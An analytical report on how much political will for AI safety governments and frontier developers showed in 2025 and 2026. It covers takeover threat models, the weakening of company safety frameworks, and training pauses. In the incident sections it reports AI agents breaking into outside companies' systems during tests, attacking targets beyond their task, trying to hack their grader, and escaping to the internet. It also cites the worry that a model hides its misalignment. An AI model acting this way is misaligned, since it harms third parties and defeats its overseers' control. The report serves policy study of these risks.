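# How much political will for AI safety exists: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

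## What political will means and the five tiers used to measure it

Political will for AI safety is how much time, money or advantage an actor with power will give up to reduce the risk from advanced AI. The actor may be a company, a legislature, a president or a foreign government. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are trying to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Researchers who think this is dangerous have written plans to reduce the danger, and the plans differ mainly in how much political will they assume. A plan that depends on a treaty is of little use if no government will sign one, and planning for a few engineers with a small computing budget wastes an opportunity if governments would do far more.

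Most of these plans address misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If misaligned systems became capable enough, they might gain control that humans cannot take back, which the literature calls AI takeover. Time matters because testing may not reveal misalignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that a clever misaligned system may realize it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. He expects that developers would have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs. Every halt gives rivals a chance to gain ground. The plans measure political will mainly in lead time,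 which is the time a developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

### Will, attention and opinion

The definition excludes attention and opinion, which are much of what people usually mean by political will but require almost no sacrifice. Millions of people have read AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario of a race that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance was one of them, according to 80,000 Hours, but reading it did not commit him to any action. Similarly, a voter who tells a pollster that AI should slow down gives up nothing and cannot slow it, at least until an election turns that opinion into a threat to someone who can.

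Public statements are harder to place. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development (Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the AI Futures Project's latest scenario). Some signatories may have risked their standing at work, but they do not set the training schedule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does have a say over one company's schedule, and in September he published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He has the power to act, but we still have to establish what he would sacrifice. An essay is evidence of will to the extent that its author then gives something up, or exposes himself to a serious penalty if he doesn't.

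The relevant losses are those an actor would have avoided had it cared only about speed, profit or national advantage. Kokotajlo compares AI with cars, which no manufacturer can make safe without spending money on seat belts and airbags. Making AI safe may mean giving up months as well as money. But if a developer finishes a model late because its chips arrived late, the lost months don't count, because it didn't give them up for safety.

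### From Plan A to Plan E

The five tiers come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The post sets out five plans in descending order of political will. Each amounts to a coordination tier, meaning a level of effort that the world, or some part of it, might reach. A published summary of the post gives the actors and lead times. Greenblatt wanted to decide where people who work on safety should put their effort, and he concluded that it should go mainly into Plans C and D. The tiers therefore describe circumstances to prepare for and do not include the rules a political scientist would use to classify cases.

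Plan A relies on strong international cooperation to gain about ten years for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff (the period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI). The fullest account of such a world is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 with Greenblatt among its six authors. They present it as a recommendation and say explicitly that it is not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to develop AI over perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single year".

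The scenario involves extensive cooperation between the United States and China. In the first year, the two governments make the owners of large data centers declare their chips, send inspectors to each other's sites and pause all new training runs, while existing models continue to serve customers. Both sides then fit data centers with devices that verify that nobody is training a new model. Development resumes under common limits, but each government still regulates its own companies. Development stops again when AI matches top human experts, and the systems at that level spend years, under guard, doing the research needed to make their successors trustworthy. In the part of his interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the constant staff contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, when hundreds of officials on each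 side called one another about details.

In Plan B the US government acts without such an agreement and secures one to three years for a focused safety effort. It can gain that time by, for example, holding a rival back or gathering its own companies into one project so that they stop racing each other. In the 2026 scenario, Plan B is sabotage of China's AI program. One variant relies on cyberattacks and supply chains, and another includes physical attack.

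In Plan C, a company makes the decision. The leading developer is two to nine months ahead of its nearest competitor and uses up that lead working on misalignment. The goal is a rapid handoff, in which AI systems take over building and checking their successors. Greenblatt allows that this handoff may be "janky". The plan assumes a lot about the company. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a comparable plan for a single responsible developer, gives its imaginary company, Magma, the sole objective of minimizing takeover-scale risks. A real developer, with investors and customers, could fall well short of Magma and still fit Plan C, provided that it let a rival close some of the gap.

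Under Plan D, the leadership will not do that. A small team inside the company cares about takeover and has limited computing power. It tries to get useful safety research out of the company's own AI systems and to prepare a plausibly safe handoff, while everyone around it works at close to full speed. Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and the only sensible task is to create political will. Greenblatt estimated that the risk of takeover rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E.

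The tiers are very unevenly spaced. In a supplement to the 2026 scenario, Eli Lifland, another of its authors, estimated what each plan would provide, and Hamamoto reports his figures. Plan A provides a million researcher-years of safety work, and Plan D provides 200. The gap in computing power is even wider, with 100 billion years of work by an H100, a standard AI chip, under Plan A and 500,000 under Plan D. Plans C and D are much closer in the length of the takeoff, which lasts about 1.1 years under C and about one year under D. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the precise numbers. If they are even roughly right, an outsider could easily recognize Plan A but might struggle to tell C from D.

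Lifland's supplement also gives thresholds that the 2025 summary lacks. A slowdown at the leading company counts as Plan C if it lasts at least a month. If domestic regulation produces a slowdown of at least two months, without sabotage of China, it counts as "C+", which falls between a company's own choice to slow down and the one to three years of Plan B. Plan D requires developers to devote at least 1 percent of their resources to safety, and anything less is Plan E. Lifland also adds a Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier progress, which is outside the five tiers but would need at least as much international enforcement as Plan A.

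The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* uses a coarser division, between work on a strong international slowdown and work on making superintelligence go well even if the race continues. That is enough for a person choosing a career, but it is too coarse for assessing political evidence, because most of what companies and governments might plausibly concede, such as a month's delay or a reporting law, would fall in the same category.

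### What an observer should see

If the world were at a given tier, there should be some evidence of it in laws, treaties or company behavior. The tests below are inferences from the two sets of definitions and use Lifland's thresholds where he gives them.

| Tier | Who must act | Lead time | What one should see | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and Chinese governments, then other countries with major AI programs or chip industries | About ten years | An agreement in force that limits frontier training; public declarations of chips; foreign inspectors or monitoring devices inside data centers | Summits, hotlines and joint declarations without inspection |
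| Plan B | The US government | One to three years | Binding limits on the pace of every US frontier developer, or one project under government control; action that holds rivals back; a large safety program that uses the time | Export controls or sabotage while US companies keep racing |
| Plan C | The leadership of the leading company | Two to nine months | A halt or marked slowdown in the leader's own capability work, for at least a month, while competitors gain; staff and computing power move to misalignment research | A later public release while the company goes on training and using stronger models internally |
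| Plan D | A small safety team inside a company | Close to none | Safety teams with their own staff and computing power, at least 1 percent of resources; development schedules that do not move for them | A published safety policy with nobody assigned to carry it out |
| Plan E | Almost nobody | None | Less than 1 percent of resources for safety; no team with a mandate to work on takeover | One broken promise at a company whose safety teams carry on |

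The rows for governments are easier to apply than the rows for companies, because statutes and the presence of inspectors in a data center are public. The 1 percent line between D and E depends on budgets that companies mostly keep private and on how broadly "safety" is defined. A broad definition could include both a filter that stops a chatbot from swearing and a study of whether a model conceals its aims. For Plan C, an observer has to know how large the company's lead was before judging how much of it the company gave up.

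The AI Futures Project's proposals from August 2026 give an idea of what a demanding domestic law would contain. Hamamoto lists four options. A government could temporarily stop companies from improving frontier capabilities, including those of models they use only internally. It could require them to reserve set shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety work that others can inspect. It could forbid them to automate AI research with any model that finished training less than nine months earlier. Or it could set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors enforce it. Any of these would slow developers down. A duty to publish a report would slow them much less, though it may help a government find out whether stricter rules are necessary.

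### Where the evidence misleads

Governments and companies make sacrifices over AI for many reasons, often unrelated to the risk of takeover. Plan B shows how a government could make such sacrifices without making AI safer. According to Hamamoto, it raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage without the slowdown, which would combine the faults of the present race with early escalation and more concentrated power. A president who cut off a rival's chips and then let American companies develop AI as fast as they could would have taken a serious risk to gain lead time and used none of it for safety. Similarly, a town that blocks a data center because of electricity prices may slow AI slightly, and that effect matters whatever the motive. But the motive helps to predict what happens next, because once prices fall, the town has no reason to keep the block, even if AI systems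 have become more dangerous.

An actor may also be willing but unable to act. A developer with no lead over its competitors cannot use one for safety work, however much its chief executive fears the outcome. Governments seeking a treaty also face a practical limit. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the 2026 scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for monitoring data centers across borders would take one to two years to get ready. Until then, the absence of a fully verified agreement is weak evidence that governments would refuse one. Whether they pay to develop the monitoring devices is a better indicator. The cost would be low. 80,000 Hours gives Kokotajlo's estimate as single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 percent on the cost of each new data center.

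Governments can use incapacity as an excuse, though. In the scenario's Plan C, negotiations between the United States and China break down because China insists on verifying compliance itself and the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. Under the definition used here, this is a shortage of will, even if a diplomat might call it a technical obstacle, because inspectors were available and the United States chose not to admit them.

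The hardest problem is timing. The tiers describe what actors will do when AI of roughly human ability is at hand, and all present evidence comes from before that moment. The gap may be short, since Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Even so, politics changes a great deal during that gap in the 2026 scenario. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that does not fundamentally alter the situation, in 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and in 2029 a president proposes a deal and China accepts. An observer who applied the table in the scenario's 2027 would place the world at Plan D and be wrong about what followed.

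Alexander defends the possibility of such a jump by citing Milton Friedman's claim that real political change happens only in crises, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready when one arrives. Dave Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". He has the stronger argument about the scenario, which assumes a wise president without explaining why there would be one. But political will could still change. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, a change he discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. His revision so soon after publication suggests that any one month's estimate of political will should carry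 a wide margin of error.

Political will can also fade before it is needed. In the scenario's Plan C, the leading company reluctantly pauses, then resumes when competitors catch up. Treaties can fail too. Astral Codex Ten cites the START agreements on nuclear arms, which lasted for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. Friedman notes that the scenario's own analysis gives a Plan A agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. So it matters whether a concession binds the people who will be in charge later. A statute with an enforcement budget, or a monitoring device already installed in a data center, is more likely to matter when near-human-level AI arrives than a pause that the same chief executive can end next month.

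## What AI companies have promised on safety and what they have withdrawn

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. A strict framework commits the company to hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready, which makes it the closest thing most companies have to a promise to slow down. How much political will such a promise shows depends on who decides when it applies and whether the company can change it once keeping it hurts its business.

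### How a framework is supposed to bind a company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company tests its models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could help a novice with basic training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

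OpenAI controls every step of this process. It designs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends what to do, and the company's top leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote. One early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, because a "sufficiently minimized" risk could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

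The halt clause had its first serious test in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated the company's Astra model as the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI had held back some Astra work in August, but by September it had settled on stronger safeguards and was preparing a release. The clause did some good by making OpenAI add protection, but it did not stop the company for long, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI writes a standard and judges that it has met it.

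OpenAI was also revising its safety rules as its models reached the thresholds in them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, whose thresholds date largely from 2023. The changes OpenAI described were stricter, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards. But OpenAI could also loosen its own rules during a crisis, and the law does little to prevent that. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices match California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond what those laws require.

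### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's supporters often cited this pledge as the main difference between the company and its competitors.

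Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The introduction to Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the company's reasons. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so one company's restraint may not reduce it. If a careful developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic had also found that fixed lists of controls for future models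 were too rigid, and it now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

Critics answered that Anthropic had changed the nature of the promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the earlier policy as unconditional, and could have said from the start if it meant to stop only if others accepted equivalent rules. The commenter called the move to a conditional policy "massive". This slightly overstates the old promise, because a footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. But that exception applied only if a rival had done so or was about to. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation.

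The timing also suggests that the old rules were about to become harder to follow. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

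Anthropic's argument is strongest for a company in the middle of the field, whose pause would hardly affect anyone else, and weaker for a leader. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a pause by the leader would take some pressure off its competitors, and the frontier might advance more slowly even if nobody else stopped. Every company can also make the same argument, and if each will stop only when the others do, all of them can justify continuing.

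Some of what replaced the pledge is useful. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". It has met some of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. Outsiders can see more of what Anthropic is doing than under the old policy, but they have less assurance that it will stop.

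An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases, but only for "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. First, it must delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It can end this delay once it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it must delay if every competitor at that level has strong protections and its own are worse. Neither requirement applies if a competitor without strong protections is close behind.

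Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, with some changes tightening it and others loosening it. In April it gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews. In July it made the duty to delay harder to trigger by ruling that the research threshold is not crossed if AI is dramatically speeding up research but overall progress stays level because other factors are slowing it.

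### Five frameworks and one question

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. Companies often revise them, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Company and version | Must the company stop? | What if a rival does less? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only for models that can automate AI research, and only if Anthropic leads or all its rivals at that level are well protected | No duty to delay |
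| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, at the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, with conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Release waits until an internal body accepts the case for safety | Its use of the listed protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Meta counts only the danger that its model uniquely adds, so a rival's release can lower the assessed risk |
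| xAI, August 2025 | No general duty to halt development; xAI may shut a system down in an emergency | xAI has so much discretion that it hardly needs an exception |

OpenAI's exception is the best known. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". To do so, OpenAI must announce that it is lowering its safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are better than blanket permission to match the least careful competitor, but OpenAI still judges the danger itself, when it has the most to lose by waiting.

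On paper, OpenAI and Meta have the clearest duties to stop, and Anthropic explains most explicitly how its duty depends on what competitors do. None of the five companies has promised to stop for as long as the danger lasts, whatever anyone else does.

### What independent raters found

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It looked at how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The best company scored 35 percent. A hypothetical company that took the best practice from every framework would score only 52 percent. Companies could therefore do much better by copying each other, but they would still fall far short of the standards of older industries.

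For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gathered evidence on 35 indicators covering companies' conduct as well as their written policies. A panel of independent experts used it to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, the category closest to the risk of AI takeover. The institute is an advocate and the grades rest on judgment, but SaferAI also gave low marks using a different method.

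Both ratings came before Anthropic dropped its pledge. The company's reputation among safety advocates has since suffered. In November 2026 a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Several prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company, some because they thought it was pushing the industry toward AI that builds its own successors.

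### Staff and computing power

Spending would be better evidence than policies, and Anthropic gave some staffing figures in November 2026. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date, and was moving more than 100 others. Many came from the teams that build its models, and the second group included several senior leaders. Moving them is a real sacrifice because experienced engineers are among the hardest resources for a frontier developer to replace.

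It is less clear how much of this effort addresses misalignment. Much of it is security work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes, for example, the repair of more than 18,000 flaws in internal systems. Preventing model theft matters a great deal for safety, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would have had good reason to do some of this work even if it cared only about profit.

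*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. In the breach, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it would expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. If the 20 percent applies to a large part of OpenAI's work, it is far above the 1 percent of resources that Lifland requires for Plan D. But monitoring is also part of operating agents that might break into other companies' systems, and the 20 percent figure reveals little about how much computing power goes to research on making future models trustworthy.

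In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, and it dissolved the team less than a year later. That history is a reason to treat such figures carefully. A company can reverse a transfer of staff or computing power as easily as it can amend a framework, and outsiders may take longer to notice.

### What companies asked of lawmakers

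Companies that say they cannot stop alone should want a law that stops everyone, but most of the industry's requests to lawmakers in early 2025 were inconsistent with wanting one. OpenAI's proposals to the White House that March included relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei instead opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard. But that standard would have required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of what he wanted to make compulsory.

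In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for much more than transparency laws and similar measures, which he wrote "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He said the risks had since become undeniable, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing of AI models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which went beyond President Trump's executive order.

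The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposal calls for a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The government could block risky models, and Congress could override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that states should remain free to regulate matters outside the federal law, such as child safety.

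OpenAI moved in the same direction. By June it had published a blueprint for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, and having it measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated ...". For instance, companies cannot submit to evaluations that no agency is yet equipped to carry out. On September 9, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI, which had offered voluntary cooperation eighteen months earlier, called for mandatory national safety rules.

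On November 30 both companies went further. Amodei proposed letting regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, which would directly slow the process that worries safety researchers most. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference between the two periods roughly shows how much more the company will accept if its competitors have to accept it too.

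OpenAI's proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* is more ambitious but less detailed. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has made a small concession by publishing its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. The company also says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. It does not say who would decide that control was at risk, or what it would do if a competitor went ahead.

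These requests are better evidence of political will than the frameworks, since a law would take the decision out of the companies' hands. But they carry little risk while Congress seems unlikely to act, because a company may sincerely want a strict law and also know that it will not have to obey one soon. In OpenAI's case, political spending suggests something different, since its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a group that fights state AI laws. Support is also far from general. Anthropic and OpenAI have made the detailed proposals, but a law that slows everyone would need Google, Meta and xAI at least to accept it.

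### Plan C on paper, Plan D in force

Anthropic's written duty to delay when it is ahead closely resembles Plan C, and both take effect when AI can do the work of AI researchers. But the duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Mathur reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. With so small a lead, Anthropic could rarely have that evidence. OpenAI's halt clause could also produce a delay as long as Plan C's, but OpenAI can end the halt by approving its own safeguards.

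The written record therefore fits Plan D better. Anthropic and OpenAI have safety staff and spend substantially on safety, probably more than Lifland's 1 percent if security and monitoring count, but their binding promises leave the pace of development almost entirely to their leaders. There is too little evidence to rule out Plan E for xAI and Meta. But some leaders may do more than their frameworks require. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November, it said that no incident had prompted the delay, and nothing in the appendix on competitors appears to have required it.

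## How much time AI companies gave up for safety in 2026

Anthropic's November delay was the latest of several. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped training, tests or releases that they could have continued. These stoppages are better evidence of political will than a framework that a company can later amend, because the lost weeks can't be recovered. But most of them followed incidents in which companies' own AI agents broke into systems without permission, so the companies may have stopped as much to repair their reputations as to improve safety.

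### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the data-processing systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took responsibility about a week later, on July 21, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behavior alarmed researchers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it.

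Other companies soon reported similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its evaluation runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organizations, which it did not name. On August 5 it emerged that Meta's Muse model had hacked another company during tests by Irregular, a security startup. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. On September 18 Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

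KTVU also lists an attempt by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, which the research lab Transluce described on September 28. The tactics resembled those of agents Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute the attempt to the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of that activity may have been much milder than a break-in, but the public cases are clearly a small part of the total.

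The incidents also showed that the companies' tests had missed problems. In its later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A developer that cannot rely on its tests has good reason to slow down while it improves them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's longest hold began before any of these cases became public. From February to June it held back Mythos, the model whose hacking ability Amodei later cited to lawmakers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary on the company, quotes Amodei's estimate that the hold probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". From early April, Anthropic also assigned many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. This work took priority over research where necessary,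 according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

OpenAI's first stoppage came immediately after the Hugging Face breach. According to its August account, it cut off frontier models in its research clusters from any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

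On August 7 OpenAI slowed work on Astra after finding that the model might have critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses on August 31. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment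 and security efforts*. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's two-week halt.

OpenAI's second halt came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training. At the end of September, it also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were concerned about unauthorized behavior.

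| Company and trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos's hacking ability | Release of Mythos | Other work, with security ahead of some research | About four months, February to June | Anthropic ended the hold in June | Tech Trenches; Gizmodo |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Other research and product work | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls | OpenAI |
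| OpenAI: the breach and early evidence about Astra | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | More than two weeks, until August 28 | The run restarted under new security requirements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: possible Critical rating for Astra | Astra's release, and Astra work without the new protections | Astra work that met the new standard | About four weeks, August 7 to September 3 | Release with limits on hacking uses | OpenAI; Axios |
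| Anthropic: its three break-ins | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models; its own tests, briefly | Most other work | Exact dates unclear | Its own tests resumed by August 31; reports differ on the outside ones | Axios; Gizmodo |
| Anthropic: the same break-ins | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Other training | Several weeks, longer for some | Most resumed by August 31 | Anthropic |
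| OpenAI: a research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Break-out tests by agents | 11 days, until October 1 | Training resumed without internet access | The Tribune |
| OpenAI: unauthorized behavior by GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's rollout | Frontier training, from October 1 | Open-ended from September 28 | Unclear | KTVU |
| Anthropic: no incident | Pretraining of its next model | Product releases | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic will extend it if safeguards are not ready | Mathur |
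| Anthropic: weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Open-ended | Still in force on November 30 | Tech Trenches |

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* gives the end of August as the date for lifting Anthropic's pause on outside evaluations, but Gizmodo found no date for this in the same announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. This delay may matter more for safety than delaying a public release, because developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones.

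### Weeks against months

OpenAI's two general halts lasted 25 days in total, less than both the two to nine months Greenblatt gives for Plan C and Lifland's looser test of one month. The hold on its largest run lasted about five and a half weeks if it began when OpenAI acknowledged the breach, but smaller runs continued during that time.

Anthropic's six weeks fall between Lifland's month and Greenblatt's two months, but they cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Mythos hold was long enough for Plan C, but it delayed only the model's release. Anthropic lost sales and part of its lead in the market, but a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to develop a stronger one.

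Anthropic's six-week delay looks more generous when compared with the lead it could have had. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead. That is a fair defense against critics who compare the delay only with the years they would like, but it assumes that Anthropic was ahead and that its rivals did not slow down too.

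Its rivals went on releasing models, and so did Anthropic:

- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built the model with its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips.
- Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, during OpenAI's second halt. On November 9 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
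- Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, and claimed first place on an index of coding agents for the last of them.

Despite these releases, the pauses may still have set the companies back, because a delay to pretraining in November affects the products that a company can sell many months later. But nobody who used only the public models would have seen the frontier slow down in the autumn of 2026.

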